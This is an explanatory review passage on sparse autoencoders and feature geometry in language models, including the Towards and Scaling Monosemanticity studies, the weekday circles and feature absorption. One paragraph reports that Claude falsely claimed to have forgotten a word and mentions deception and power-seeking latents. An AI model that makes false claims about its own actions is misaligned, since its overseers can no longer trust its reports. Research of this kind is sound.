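Bricken and colleagues held a weaker version of the argument. They took no position on whether a network consists of features or whether features are only a convenient way to describe it afterwards. A convenient description can still be useful, for example for detecting computer code in a text. But it is a poor basis for claims about what a network never does, because the network might use something the description leaves out.

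### How a sparse autoencoder works

An autoencoder is a network that learns to reproduce its own input. A sparse autoencoder takes an activation vector h from the model under study, converts it into a longer list f, most of whose entries are zero, and rebuilds h from that list. The entries of f are the latents. In the version that Bricken and colleagues used, the encoder computes

f = ReLU(W_enc(h − b_dec) + b_enc)

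and the decoder computes

ĥ = W_dec f + b_dec.

If h has m entries and there are n latents, W_enc has n rows and W_dec has n columns. The i-th row of W_enc determines how strongly latent i responds to h. The i-th column of W_dec is the direction that the latent adds to the reconstruction. Training adjusts the matrices and the biases to minimize the average of

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ.

Like Olshausen and Field's cost, this one combines the reconstruction error with a sparsity penalty, here an L1 penalty. The columns of W_dec must have length 1. Otherwise, the autoencoder could reduce the penalty by making the latents smaller and the columns longer, without making the latents any sparser.

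Suppose a layer has two dimensions and three features whose directions are 120 degrees apart: (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). If only the first feature is active, with the value 2, then h = (2, 0). An encoder that uses these directions and has no biases gets the readouts 2, −1 and −1. The ReLU turns them into 2, 0 and 0, which are the correct feature values, and the decoder rebuilds (2, 0) exactly. A dictionary with the directions (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71) could also rebuild h, but it would need two latents with a value of 1.41 each. Their sum would be 2.83 instead of 2, so the penalty would be higher than with the first dictionary.

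The encoder does the same job as the second half of the toy model. The match is closest in the design used by Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, where the decoder is the transpose of the encoder:

f = ReLU(Mh + b)

ĥ = Mᵀf.

The toy model compresses its input with h = Wx and reads it out with x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b). If M = Wᵀ, the autoencoder's encoder is the toy model's readout and its decoder is the toy model's compression. Only the order of the two steps differs, since the autoencoder starts with a low-dimensional vector, expands it and then compresses the result.

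Elhage and colleagues knew the toy model's features and could penalize the network for getting them wrong. A sparse autoencoder receives only the activation vector h, so its training relies on a sparsity penalty instead of known features. Because this penalty favors a sparse description of any set of vectors, sparse latents are not in themselves evidence that the model has sparse features.

Dictionary learning offers more powerful algorithms than the autoencoder, which solve a separate optimization problem or run a search for each vector. Bricken and colleagues tried several but chose the autoencoder because it can handle billions of vectors and because they worried that a stronger algorithm might extract features the model cannot access. The encoder consists of a matrix multiplication and a ReLU, much like an MLP layer, so it should be about as good at reading features as the model is.

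The penalty also distorts the values of the latents. Suppose one latent has to reconstruct the number 2 and λ = 1. The loss is (2 − f)² + f, which is lowest at f = 1.5, so the autoencoder's value is 25% too low. This effect, called shrinkage, motivated several later designs.

### Known features in artificial data

Three months after the toy models paper, Sharkey, Braun and Millidge (2022) published *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*, an interim report from the AI company Conjecture. They tested the method on data whose features they knew. They drew feature directions at random, twice as many as there were dimensions, and added up a few at a time to make artificial activation vectors. To make the data more realistic, they made some features occur more often than others and introduced correlations between features. Then they trained sparse autoencoders on the vectors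 alone.

To score the result, they found the most similar learned direction for each true feature and averaged the cosine similarities. Somewhat to their surprise, the autoencoders recovered the true features almost completely. This worked with one to eight times as many latents as true features, and across an almost tenfold range of penalty weights. Outside those ranges the method failed, and the failure didn't always show up in the reconstruction error, because an autoencoder with too weak a penalty could rebuild the vectors accurately from the wrong directions.

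This is a problem for work on real models, where the true features are unknown. Sharkey and colleagues therefore searched the artificial data for indirect signs of success. Dead latents, which never activate, began to appear when the dictionary was too large or the penalty too strong. The two parts of the loss stayed nearly flat over the range of penalties that worked. Because there are many wrong solutions but only one right one, they also compared dictionaries of different sizes, and found that these matched when they were large enough.

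Sharkey and colleagues then trained autoencoders on the MLP activations of a small six-layer language model, and the signs did not match. Even the largest dictionaries had no dead latents, and dictionaries of different sizes often learned quite different directions. They thought the dictionaries might have been too small, the training too short, or the data too noisy. They also considered that language models might have no consistent features to recover, for instance because each feature varies over a range of directions.

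Taken at face value, the absence of dead latents implied that a model with 256 dimensions had more than 100,000 features. Sharkey and colleagues called the evidence very weak, but noted that with so many features per dimension, decoding a large model might cost more than training it. In a later retrospective, Sharkey regretted giving the number because many readers made too much of it, and strongly suspected that the autoencoders had not trained for long enough.

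*[Replication] Conjecture's Sparse Coding in Toy Models* (2023) reproduced the result on artificial data with new code, and Trenton Bricken at Anthropic and Adam Shai did so separately. The result supports the fourth premise for data built to satisfy the first two.

### First results on language models

Cunningham and colleagues, whose project Sharkey supervised, applied the method to the residual streams of two open models, Pythia-70M (512 dimensions) and Pythia-410M (1,024 dimensions). They had no true features to compare the latents against, so they measured how easy the latents were to interpret, using an automated method that Bills and colleagues at OpenAI had introduced earlier in 2023. In this method, a language model reads passages on which a latent is active and writes a description of what they have in common. It then uses the description to predict the latent's activity on other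 passages. The score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activity.

Cunningham and colleagues scored 150 latents per layer and compared them with the stream's own coordinates, random directions, and the directions found by principal component analysis and by independent component analysis, which looks for statistically independent signals. The latents scored far higher in the early layers. By layer 4 they scored about the same as independent component analysis, and in the final layer they were hardly better than the alternatives. Cunningham and colleagues suggested that the autoencoders might work less well in later layers, or that the automated method might work poorly there because later features are more complex and best explained by their effect on the output.

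Although the latents scored higher than the alternatives, their scores were not always high. The first five latents in one early layer scored 0.33, −0.11, 0.55, 0.57 and 0.19. The latent that scored 0.55 responded to the letter W and words beginning with it. The latent that scored −0.11 was described as "actions performed by a subject or object", which was useless for predicting its activity. The test also mixed random passages with those that activated the latent most. Bricken and colleagues point out that for a unit that is usually inactive, this mainly tests whether the description can distinguish strong activity from none.

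Cunningham and colleagues also tested whether the latents affect the model's behavior. Given the sentence "Then, Alice and Bob went to the store. Alice gave a snack to", a language model should continue with "Bob". They ran Pythia-410M on a version with Vanessa in place of Bob, recorded the latents, and copied some of those values into a run on the original sentence. They had to change fewer latents than principal components to bring the predictions equally close to those for the Vanessa sentence. A dictionary trained without the sparsity penalty had no advantage over principal components. But the sparser dictionaries rebuilt the activations less accurately, which limited how close the edited model's predictions could get, no matter how many latents they changed.

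### "Towards Monosemanticity"

A few weeks later, Bricken and colleagues published a much more detailed study of a simpler model, a one-layer transformer with 512 MLP neurons. In such a model, each latent's effect on the output is nearly linear and therefore easy to calculate. They trained autoencoders with between 512 and 131,072 latents on 8 billion activation vectors, and concentrated on one with 4,096.

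One of its latents responds to Arabic script. Only 0.13% of the training text is in Arabic script, but it accounts for 81% of the tokens on which the latent is active. That share rises to 98% when the latent is strongly active and falls to 25% when it is barely active. The neuron whose activity matches the latent best responds to a mixture of non-English languages, so someone who looked only at neurons would miss the latent. Removing it made the model worse at predicting Arabic text. A second transformer, trained from a different random start, produced a latent whose activity had a correlation of 0.91 with that of the original.

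A latent's effect on the model's predictions is stronger evidence than its pattern of activity. The autoencoder is trained only on activation vectors, so it could pick up regularities of the text that the model never uses. If a latent that responds to Arabic also raises the probability of Arabic tokens, the training method did not produce that agreement, because it uses no information about what later parts of the model do with the latents. Bricken and colleagues acknowledged that they chose this latent, and the others they studied closely, for ease of analysis.

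To test how interpretable typical latents were, Adam Jermyn, one of the paper's authors, rated latents and neurons without knowing which were which. His scores took account of how consistently a unit's activity and its effect on the output fit a single explanation. He rated examples from the whole range of activity, because many neurons seem to have one meaning at their strongest and several at weaker levels. The ratings covered 162 units and 412 levels of activity. The median score was 12 for latents and 0 for neurons, where anything above 8 counted as quite interpretable and 0 meant he could not form a hypothesis. The difference is very large, but it rests on one person's judgment and a small sample.

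Automated ratings gave the same result. Claude, Anthropic's language model, predicted the activity of latents from descriptions much better than the activity of neurons. In another test, Claude had to judge from the description whether a unit would make a given token more likely. It was right 74% of the time for latents and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for guessing.

Bricken and colleagues also measured how much of the layer's contribution to the model's performance the latents capture. With 4,096 latents, replacing the layer's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction raised the model's loss 21% as much as setting the activations to zero did, so the dictionary preserved 79% of the layer's benefit. A dictionary with 131,072 latents preserved 94.5%. The researchers advised caution about these figures because they expected a long tail of rare features, so that each further percent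 would take more latents than the last.

As a control, *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023) trained an autoencoder on a copy of the transformer with randomly shuffled weights. Many of the resulting latents each responded to a single token, and the others were hard to interpret. The paper presented this as evidence that the trained model's latents reflect something the model had learned. However, the comparison relied on inspecting the latents, and *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025) later found broadly similar quality metrics for random and trained transformers. A good automated rating therefore does not by itself show that a latent reflects what a model has learned.

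### "Scaling Monosemanticity"

In May 2024, Templeton and colleagues applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model that Anthropic had released two months before. They trained three autoencoders, with about 1, 4 and 34 million latents, on the residual stream halfway through the model. On average, fewer than 300 latents were active on a token, and the reconstructions accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations. About 2% of the latents were dead in the smallest autoencoder, 35% in the middle one and 65% in the largest, which had roughly 12 million in use.

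Some latents responded to abstract things. One was active on references to the Golden Gate Bridge in many languages and on photographs of it, although the autoencoder was trained only on text. Another responded to errors in code in several programming languages, including misspelled variable names and division by zero, but not to misspellings in ordinary English.

Templeton and colleagues then held latents at fixed values while the model ran, a technique called steering. When they set the bridge latent to ten times its highest observed value, Claude described itself as the Golden Gate Bridge. When they turned up the code error latent, Claude produced an error message for a correct program. These results show that the directions affect the output in the expected way, but at strengths the model does not normally reach.

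Setting latents to zero gives a better idea of what they do in normal operation. When Claude had to name the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball, latents for Bryant and for California were among those that affected the answer. When it was asked about his team's biggest rival, the California latent had little effect. Templeton and colleagues called the example somewhat cherry-picked, and other prompts gave less informative results.

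For a fairer sample, they had Claude 3 Opus, a larger model, describe 100 random latents and 100 random neurons and predict their activity. Its predictions were significantly more accurate for the latents. To check that the autoencoder had not simply found neurons from earlier layers, they compared a random subset of latents with all of those neurons. For 82% of these latents, no neuron had a correlation above 0.3.

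Templeton and colleagues also found latents related to deception, power-seeking, flattery and biological weapons. When they asked Claude to forget a word, it falsely claimed to have done so. When they increased the activation of a latent for internal conflict, it revealed the word and said that it could not forget it. However, they said they had not shown any latent to be useful for safety. A model needs to represent lying to process a novel, so a latent for deception does not show that the model deceives anyone. They also had not rigorously compared steering with other methods.

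They also had no way to tell how good a dictionary was. Training minimizes a weighted sum of reconstruction error and a sparsity penalty. They described this objective as only a proxy for interpretability, and they did not know how to weight the two terms. They also wrote that the theory of features and superposition itself "still isn't that tested".

The dictionaries were also far from complete. Claude could name every London borough, but the largest dictionary had latents for only about 60% of them. Whether a concept had its own latent depended largely on how often it came up in the training text. From this pattern, Templeton and colleagues estimated that a concept mentioned once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary with around a billion working latents, although the model might also represent it through a combination of more general ones. They thought they were probably orders of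 magnitude short of finding all the features, and that finding the rest with existing methods would take much more computing power than training Claude had. Elhage and colleagues had wanted a complete list of features so that researchers could make claims about what a model never does. Without one, researchers could still look for and study particular features, but they could not make those claims.

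## Premise one: each feature is a single direction

The linear representation hypothesis combines three claims. The first is that features add up, so the activation vector for an angry text in French is the sum of a contribution for anger and a contribution for French. The second is that each contribution lies along a single line, so only its length varies from text to text. The third and boldest is that a network represents everything this way. Researchers have used the same name for all three, but the evidence for each is different. For example, a feature that needs two dimensions would contradict the second claim but not the first.

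### What the toy model assumed

All three claims are true of the toy model because of its equation, h = Wx. Elhage and colleagues said only that they expected linear representations to be widespread in real networks, and they gave three reasons. A neuron that matches its input against a template naturally produces a linear feature, because it fires more strongly when the match is better. The next layer can read a linear feature in one step, since each of its neurons starts by taking a weighted sum. And a network that has learned what to do with one direction can apply this to combinations of features it has never seen.

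For features with several dimensions, *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) refers readers to an appendix called "What about Multidimensional Features?", which never appeared. Chris Olah, a co-author of the paper, admitted this in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) and said the 2022 definition had confused being one-dimensional with behaving linearly in the mathematical sense. He now wanted "linear" to mean only the latter. Features must combine by addition, and scaling a feature's vector must change the feature's intensity without changing its meaning. A feature that meets both conditions can have any number of dimensions.

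Olah thought this kind of linearity mattered far more than how many dimensions a feature has. If some features turned out to have several dimensions, most interpretability work could continue with small changes. If features did not combine by addition, researchers would have to rethink even how to interpret a network's weights.

### A prediction about Othello

The most striking evidence that features add up comes from a transformer trained on the board game Othello. Martin Wattenberg and colleagues trained it to predict the next move in games of random legal moves. They tried to read the state of the board from its activations with probes, small models trained to predict a property from an activation vector. A probe with a hidden layer could tell with high accuracy whether a square was empty, black or white. When the researchers changed the activations until this probe's output matched a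 different board, the transformer predicted moves that were legal on the new board, so it seemed to compute the board and use it. But linear probes could not recover the board, which looked like significant evidence against the linear representation hypothesis.

Olah suggested that the model might represent the board linearly in terms of other features. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher who had the same idea independently, tested it and described the result in a comment published with the paper by Elhage and colleagues. The model predicts moves for both players, and it represents each piece as belonging to the player whose turn it is or to the opponent. A linear probe for "mine" and "theirs" recovered the board. When Nanda edited the board by changing the activations along the probe's directions, the model played legal moves for the edited board.

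The earlier linear probes failed because they couldn't combine "mine" or "theirs" with whose turn it was to work out a piece's color. Suppose the model stores +1 along some direction if the piece on a square is "mine" and −1 if it is "theirs". A black piece then gives +1 when Black is about to move and −1 when White is, so over a whole game the value doesn't reveal the piece's color by itself. A probe with a hidden layer can combine the value with whose turn it is.

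Nanda considered the result notable because the hypothesis had made a prediction that went against the evidence at the time and could easily have failed. But the prediction was informal, and Elhage and colleagues had pointed out that whether a representation is linear depends on what one takes the features to be. A failed probe therefore cannot refute the hypothesis by itself, since someone can always propose different features. In this case the proposal was simple, and Nanda could check it by editing the board. The evidence still comes from one small model of a synthetic game.

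The result is also weak evidence about how many dimensions a feature has. Olah points out in the Anthropic update that experiments that read a property with a linear probe, or change behavior by adding a vector, test whether features behave linearly. If a feature is a whole plane, each meaning within that plane has its own direction, and a probe for that meaning will find it.

### Circles for days and months

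Finding features that really need several dimensions requires ruling out combinations of simpler ones. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) call a feature reducible if, after some rotation and shift of its space, it either splits into statistically independent parts, as a location might split into latitude and longitude, or is a mixture, in which some of the inputs occupy a lower-dimensional part of the space. Dog breeds that each have their own axis and never occur together form a mixture. They call all other features irreducible.

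A continuous circle is irreducible. Its two coordinates are not independent, because knowing one leaves at most two possible values for the other. It is also not a mixture, because no straight line contains more than two of its points. Seven isolated points on a circle, one for each day of the week, would strictly count as a mixture, because a line through Monday and Tuesday contains all the points for those two days. Engels and colleagues use softer versions of both tests, which score how close a set of points comes to having independent coordinates or being a mixture.

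They searched for such features in two open language models, GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, using sparse autoencoders. They grouped latents with similar decoder directions, rebuilt the activations from one group at a time and looked at the shape of the result. In GPT-2 they found the days of the week, the months and the years of the 20th century, each in order around a circle. In Mistral they found the days and months. The three GPT-2 circles ranked 9th, 15th and 28th out of 1,000 groups on a combined score for irreducibility. The shapes are closer to cones, because a further direction encodes how strongly the feature is present and sets the circle's radius.

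Engels and colleagues then tested whether models use the circles, with prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 such questions correctly, and Llama 3 8B answered 29. On 144 similar questions about months, Mistral answered 125 correctly and Llama answered 143. The researchers found the plane in which the starting day lies on a circle, moved the activation to another day's position in that plane, and replaced everything outside the plane with its average over all prompts. In early layers, this shifted the answer toward the new day almost as much as replacing the whole layer's activations did. When they moved the activation to points throughout the plane, the answer depended on the point's angle around the circle.

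So these models read the starting day from a two-dimensional plane, but they may not do the addition by rotating around the circle. GPT-2 has the circles too, but it got only 8 of the 49 weekday questions right. In later work, Feucht and colleagues (2026) concluded that Llama uses ordinary base-10 addition to reason about cyclic concepts, even though it represents them in a circle.

Engels and colleagues were also unsure why they had not found more features of this kind. There may be few of them, most may have more than two dimensions, or the grouping method may miss them.

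### What a sparse autoencoder does to a circle

Suppose a feature can lie anywhere on a circle of radius 1. A latent can't be negative, so one way to cover the plane is with four latents that point right, up, left and down. The autoencoder can then rebuild every point exactly, but most points need two active latents. For the point at 45 degrees, each active latent has the value 0.71, and together they add 1.41 to the sparsity penalty. A single latent pointing at that spot would add only 1. The penalty therefore favors placing more latents around the circle. With 12 evenly spaced latents, any point can be rebuilt exactly for a penalty of at most 1.04.

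The alternative is to use only the nearest latent and accept some error. With n evenly spaced latents, the average squared error is

1/2 − (n/4π) sin(2π/n).

This error is 18% of the squared radius for four latents, 2.3% for 12 and 0.6% for 24. Doubling the number of latents cuts the error to roughly a quarter, but it never reaches zero. The number of latents the autoencoder uses to cover the circle depends on the size of the dictionary and the strength of the penalty, so someone who counted latents would count one feature 12 or 24 times. Dictionaries also split general features into more specific ones, so a growing number of latents does not by itself indicate a circle.

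This does no harm for some purposes, such as detecting mentions of Tuesday, which only requires a latent that fires on Tuesday. Seven latents can also reconstruct seven fixed points without error. But a list of the latents' descriptions leaves out the order of the days, so it doesn't show that Tuesday is next to Wednesday and not Saturday.

However, the decoder still preserves the order of the days. For seven evenly spaced days, the directions of neighboring days have a cosine similarity of 0.62, those two days apart −0.22 and those three days apart −0.90. This allowed Engels and colleagues to recover the circles by grouping latents. In layer 8 of Mistral, they could change the model's answers almost as well with the plane found from latents as with one fitted directly to the prompts. The plane found from latents also worked much better in other layers. Two layers earlier, using it still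 made the model score the new day an average of 2.32 points higher than the old one, whereas the fitted plane had almost no effect.

Researchers can therefore recover the structure if the dictionary has enough latents on the circle and they think to group them. Describing the circle as separate latents is most limiting when one wants to explain a computation. If a model did add two days by rotating the plane, a single rotation would describe the operation, but a description in terms of latents would need seven connections, one from each day to the day two places later. Adding three days would need another seven. The list of connections would not show that they were all one operation.

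### Whether the ring is filled in

Treating a continuous feature as a set of separate tiles loses more if the model uses the points between them. Olah suggested testing whether a model represents midnight on Tuesday as lying between Tuesday and Wednesday, which would be some evidence for a continuous feature rather than a set of separate ones. Engels and colleagues found a hint of this in Mistral, where "very early on Monday" lay slightly toward Sunday and "very late on Monday" slightly toward Tuesday.

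In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) examined this much more closely, mainly in Llama 3.1 8B. They gave the model sentences like "It was {time} on {day}." with 22 different hours and saw the same shifts. But the largest shift was 6.3 degrees, while neighboring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", produced shifts of similar size. Almost all the variation between hours (99.8%) lay outside the weekday plane.

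They also tested which directions the model uses to predict the hour. They took prompts that end just before an hour, such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around", and moved the activation along the ring, up to halfway toward the next day. The predicted hour changed by less than 0.02 hours. Moving the activation the same distance along the separate direction for early and late changed the prediction by one to two hours. Llama therefore seems to add the time of day to the weekday, much as the original hypothesis predicts.

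Other experiments fit this picture. When Gupta and colleagues moved the activation around the ring in equal steps at an early layer, the model's output barely changed near each day but changed quickly between days. For sentences that left the day uncertain, such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", the activation moved toward the center, staying close to the line from the center to one of the two days rather than landing between them. In about 33,000 excerpts from web text, the activations for the same day were widely scattered, mostly because the preceding text shifts all seven days together. After the researchers subtracted this shift, the activations formed seven clusters.

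Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) found that a model's outputs change smoothly as one moves the activation around the weekday ring. Gupta and colleagues attribute this to the layer used in that study, which was close to the output. A change in the activation at that layer passes almost directly into the model's scores for the next token, so a smooth movement gives a smooth result whether or not the model uses the points between weekdays.

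This makes the weekday circle a much weaker counterexample than it first seemed. Seven directions, each varying in length, describe most of what Gupta and colleagues saw, and a dictionary with one latent per day would lose little except the days' circular arrangement. But one would expect separate states with only seven days, and the researchers did not test continuous quantities such as color. They also caution that the names of the days are separate tokens, which explains much of the step-like pattern, and that nobody fully understands why models are less sensitive around some activations than others.

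If the days are separate features, their circular order still needs an explanation. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) provide one in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*. They trained the toy model's autoencoder on real text, using a hidden layer of 1,000 dimensions. Each input was a list of ones and zeros recording which of 10,000 common words appeared in a stretch of Wikipedia. Every word had its own direction by construction, so no feature was multidimensional. Yet the directions for the 12 months formed a circle in calendar order when plotted in the plane where they varied most. Neighboring months tend to appear in the same texts, and a standard analysis of the raw word lists, without a neural network, gave the same circle. Seasonal words lined up with their months, as "Christmas" did with "December".

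A circle in the activations is therefore not enough to show that a model has a circular feature, because one-dimensional features that occur together in a circular pattern can also produce one. The interventions by Engels and colleagues are better evidence than the shape, although, except in the sweep over the whole plane, they too used only the positions of actual days.

### Curves inside a small subspace

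Counting gives a stronger case for curved features, because a count can take many values and nearby values matter. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee et al., 2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, breaks lines in fixed-width text. To do this, the model must track how many characters the current line already contains. The paper found that the model represents this number as a position along a curve (a one-dimensional manifold) in a low-dimensional subspace. In the sparse dictionary, a family of latents covers the curve. Each latent responds to a certain range of counts, much as place cells in an animal's brain respond to particular locations. Attention heads then twist the curve so that the model can compare the count with the line's width.

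A list of latents would hide the model's method here. It would contain one latent for lines of around 40 characters and another for lines of around 50, but the model works by twisting the whole curve. Gurnee and colleagues could explain the latents once they had found the curve, but they would have had a hard time explaining the twist from the latents alone.

Defenders of the linear picture can reply that the curve still lies in a small linear subspace. The activation vector remains a sum, with the subspace contributing one term to it, and the rest of the theory needs only a small repair. Engels and colleagues write the repaired version as

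h = V₁f₁ + V₂f₂ + V₃f₃ + …,

where each fᵢ is now a short list of numbers instead of a single one, and each Vᵢ is a matrix whose columns span that feature's subspace. Different subspaces must be almost perpendicular, as single directions were before. Engels and colleagues themselves say that their circles are linear in this sense.

The reply answers the objection that curved features refute linearity, but it is less helpful to someone who wants a list of features, because a curve contains infinitely many directions and none need be more fundamental than its neighbors. The subspace may also have more dimensions than the shape suggests. Nearby points on a curve have almost parallel directions, which makes them hard to tell apart, and Olah suspects that models bend such curves through extra dimensions to separate them. If so, a researcher who kept only the two or three dimensions that show the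 curve most clearly might discard the information that separates nearby values.

The premise is thus false, at least for character counts, and sparse autoencoders give no indication when it fails. But the failure is fairly mild. By 2026 several groups were trying to recover manifolds directly, an approach that still decomposes activations into a sum and changes only the parts, from single directions to manifolds.

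### Whether everything is a feature

The claim that networks represent everything as directions is much harder to defend. *Recurrent neural networks learn to store and generate sequences using non-linear representations* (Csordás et al., 2024) reports a counterexample in small networks that read a sequence of tokens and then repeat it. The networks distinguished positions in the sequence by magnitude instead of direction.

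In a simplified version, token A is (1, 0), token B is (0, 1), and each position's contribution is a tenth the size of the previous one. The sequence "A B" becomes (1, 0.1) and "B A" becomes (0.1, 1). A lies along the same direction in either position, so no direction or subspace belongs to the second position. To read the second token, the network has to identify the largest contribution, subtract it, and read what remains, like peeling an onion. The representation is still a sum of contributions, but shrinking A's contribution to a tenth changes its meaning from "A came first" to "A came second", which breaks Olah's other condition.

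A sparse autoencoder that looked for directions would find A and B but miss their order. However, only the smallest networks relied entirely on this nonlinear scheme, while larger ones used linear representations. That fits the doubts of Elhage and colleagues about nonlinear codes. They estimated that packing two numbers into one would need 36 neurons to beat linear compression.

Adding features together also loses track of which ones belong together. If a text mentions a red triangle and a blue square, the sum of "red", "triangle", "blue" and "square" is the same vector as for a blue triangle and a red square. A dictionary could list all four features correctly and still leave out which color belongs to which shape. Neuroscientists call this the binding problem, and Elhage and colleagues said in a footnote that they had not dealt with it. A network could have a separate feature for every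 combination, which would greatly increase the number of features, or it could use different directions for the first object and the second. *Relational Composition in Neural Networks* (2024) considers how mechanisms for combining features might affect the search for interpretable ones.

The LessWrong essay *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* questions the assumption that any mechanism in a network can be usefully broken down into directions with specific functions. In the comments, the essay's writer says that a mechanism that is hard to express in these terms would be evidence against the assumption, but that people could still rescue it by defining "feature" more vaguely. Elhage and colleagues had allowed for this in 2022, noting that even nonlinear codes can be described as linear ones with more exotic features. With a definition that loose, no experiment could show that a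 network contains anything other than features, but researchers would also learn much less about what the network does from a complete list of them.

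## Premise two: features are sparse and independent

The toy model's features were mostly rare and independent, but the features of real text often depend on one another. Every elephant is an animal, Christmas tends to come up with December, and a passage about French poetry is unlikely to involve Harry Potter. Some properties are also not rare, such as position in the sentence, which a language model needs to represent at every token.

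### What the toy model does with dependent features

Elhage and colleagues ran a few experiments in which the features depended on one another. Features in a correlated set are either all active or all zero, much as fur, ears and eyes appear together in photographs of animals. In an anticorrelated set, only one feature can be active at a time.

The networks stored correlated features at right angles when they had enough dimensions. With fewer dimensions, they placed the features side by side, so that each raised the other's readout, and with fewer still, they merged them into a single direction. Anticorrelated features tended to share a dimension, usually by pointing in opposite directions.

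The case of two features in one dimension shows why. Giving them opposite directions causes an error only when both are active, and the squared error then averages 1/3. If the features are never active together, sharing a dimension causes no error. If they are always active together, with probability p, the loss is p/3, which is worse than dropping one of them. Merging them with the weights (0.71, 0.71) reduces the loss to p/12. The network then outputs the average of the two values for both features, so it loses only the difference between them.

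In one experiment, a network had two dimensions to represent six features, grouped in three pairs. The two features in a pair were always active together. When the features were rare, the network arranged them in a hexagon, with the members of each pair next to each other. As the features became more common, the members of each pair moved closer together until they merged, which is the same result principal component analysis gives.

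In a larger network with two sets of correlated features, the features within each set were almost perpendicular, even though the network as a whole was in superposition. If the same is true of real models, the features active in a text on one topic may barely interfere with one another, and researchers could study them with simpler methods.

These experiments concern how a network stores dependent features, not whether a sparse autoencoder can recover them. In 2022, Sharkey and colleagues included some correlations in their artificial data, and their autoencoders still recovered the features. Researchers later found several conditions under which recovery fails.

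### Splitting and absorption

Bricken and colleagues noticed that a single latent in a small dictionary often corresponds to several more specific latents in a larger one. A latent for mathematics, for example, might split into one for algebra and another for geometry. This is called feature splitting, and it is often harmless. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an autoencoder with one latent for tokens that start with a lowercase "l" and another for tokens that start with a capital "L". Anyone who wants to detect both can combine the two latents.

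"A is for Absorption" describes a more troublesome kind of splitting, which it names absorption. A general latent appears to track a concept but doesn't activate on some examples of it, and a more specific latent activates instead.

Suppose a model stores "animal" along the direction a and "elephant" along a perpendicular direction e, both of length 1. If we ignore everything else in the text, an elephant gives the activation vector a + e and any other animal gives a. Elephants appear in 1% of inputs and other animals in 9%. We would like the dictionary to have one latent for each direction. Both latents would then have the value 1 for an elephant, and only the "animal" latent would for any other animal, so the average sparsity penalty, before multiplying by λ, would be 0.09 × 1 + 0.01 × 2 = 0.11.

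Changing both latents lowers the average penalty. The encoder direction of the animal latent becomes a − e instead of a, so the latent still has the value 1 for other animals but 1 − 1 = 0 for elephants. The decoder direction of the elephant latent becomes 0.71a + 0.71e, and the latent has the value 1.41 for an elephant, which gives a + e. The average penalty is now 0.09 × 1 + 0.01 × 1.41 = 0.104. Both dictionaries reconstruct every input perfectly, so training favors the second one, in which the "animal" latent represents only animals other than elephants.

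Chanin and colleagues prove a more general result for decoder directions of any length. If δ measures the degree of absorption, from 0 for none to 1 for complete, the penalty is

p₁₁(2 − δ) + p₁₀,

where p₁₁ is the probability of the specific feature together with the general one and p₁₀ is the probability of the general feature alone. The penalty falls steadily as δ rises. Requiring directions of length 1, as in the elephant example, makes the saving smaller but does not eliminate it.

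Experiments with autoencoders trained on four artificial features confirmed this. When the features were independent, the autoencoder recovered all four perfectly. When a specific feature could occur only with a more general one, absorption appeared. It also appeared when the dependence was not strict. If the specific feature occurred without the general one 5% of the time, the general latent still responded to the combination, but with a value of 0.67 instead of 1.

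"A is for Absorption" looked for absorption in a real model, Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google. It tested for the first letter of a word because this property can be checked for every input. Gemma can usually name the letter when asked. For each letter, the paper trained a linear probe on the residual stream and found the closest latent in each autoencoder of Gemma Scope, a public collection from Google DeepMind. None of the autoencoders identified first letters as well as the probes did.

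One autoencoder had a latent that seemed to detect words starting with S, with an F1 score of 0.81 (a score of 1 would mean it detected every such word and nothing else). But it did not respond to "short", although the probe did. Instead, a latent for variants of the word "short" was active. This latent's direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the probe, about a fifth of the main latent's, but the latent was about five times as active, so it contributed a similar amount of the "starts with S" direction. Setting it to zero made the model much less likely to answer "S", but had no significant effect if the researchers first removed the probe's direction from the latent. The model was therefore getting the letter from the part of the "short" latent that lay along the probe's direction.

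Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every autoencoder they tested, including hundreds of public ones. Their count is conservative because it only includes cases in which the main latent does not activate at all and one other latent clearly dominates. But first letters may be an extreme case, since every word has one and the word determines it. The rates may be lower for other concepts.

Absorption was more common in larger and sparser dictionaries. This is a problem for the plan to list every feature, because Templeton and colleagues expected to need far larger dictionaries to find the rare ones. A latent for deception could also fail to activate on kinds of deception that have their own latents. Someone who looked only at the texts that activate it most strongly would not notice.

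### Too few latents, or too few active at once

Absorption requires a dictionary with room for both features. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) studies what happens when there is room for only one. The latent represents just one of the features if they are independent, but mixes them if they are dependent. The paper calls this mixing hedging.

In one of their examples, the first feature is active on 25% of inputs. The second is active on a fifth of those inputs and never without the first. Each has the value 1 when active. A latent that points exactly along the first feature misses the second on 5% of inputs, for an average squared error of 0.05. Without biases, tilting the latent 13 degrees toward the second feature reduces the error to 0.038. The trained autoencoder learned roughly this mixture, with the second feature about a quarter as strong as the first. A higher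 sparsity penalty didn't prevent this, because the tilt doesn't make the latent active more often. When the features tended not to occur together, the latent contained a negative amount of the second feature.

To measure hedging in a language model, Chanin and colleagues added 64 latents to a trained autoencoder and continued training. If the old latents had been mixing in features that the new latents now covered, the old latents should lose those components and their directions should shift. The researchers compared this shift with the shift in a copy trained for equally long without the extra latents. They found some hedging at every size from 128 to 65,536 latents, though much less in the larger dictionaries. When they added a single latent to one autoencoder, it began responding to stylesheets in web pages. The old latent that changed the most was one for the HTML attribute that links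 to such files.

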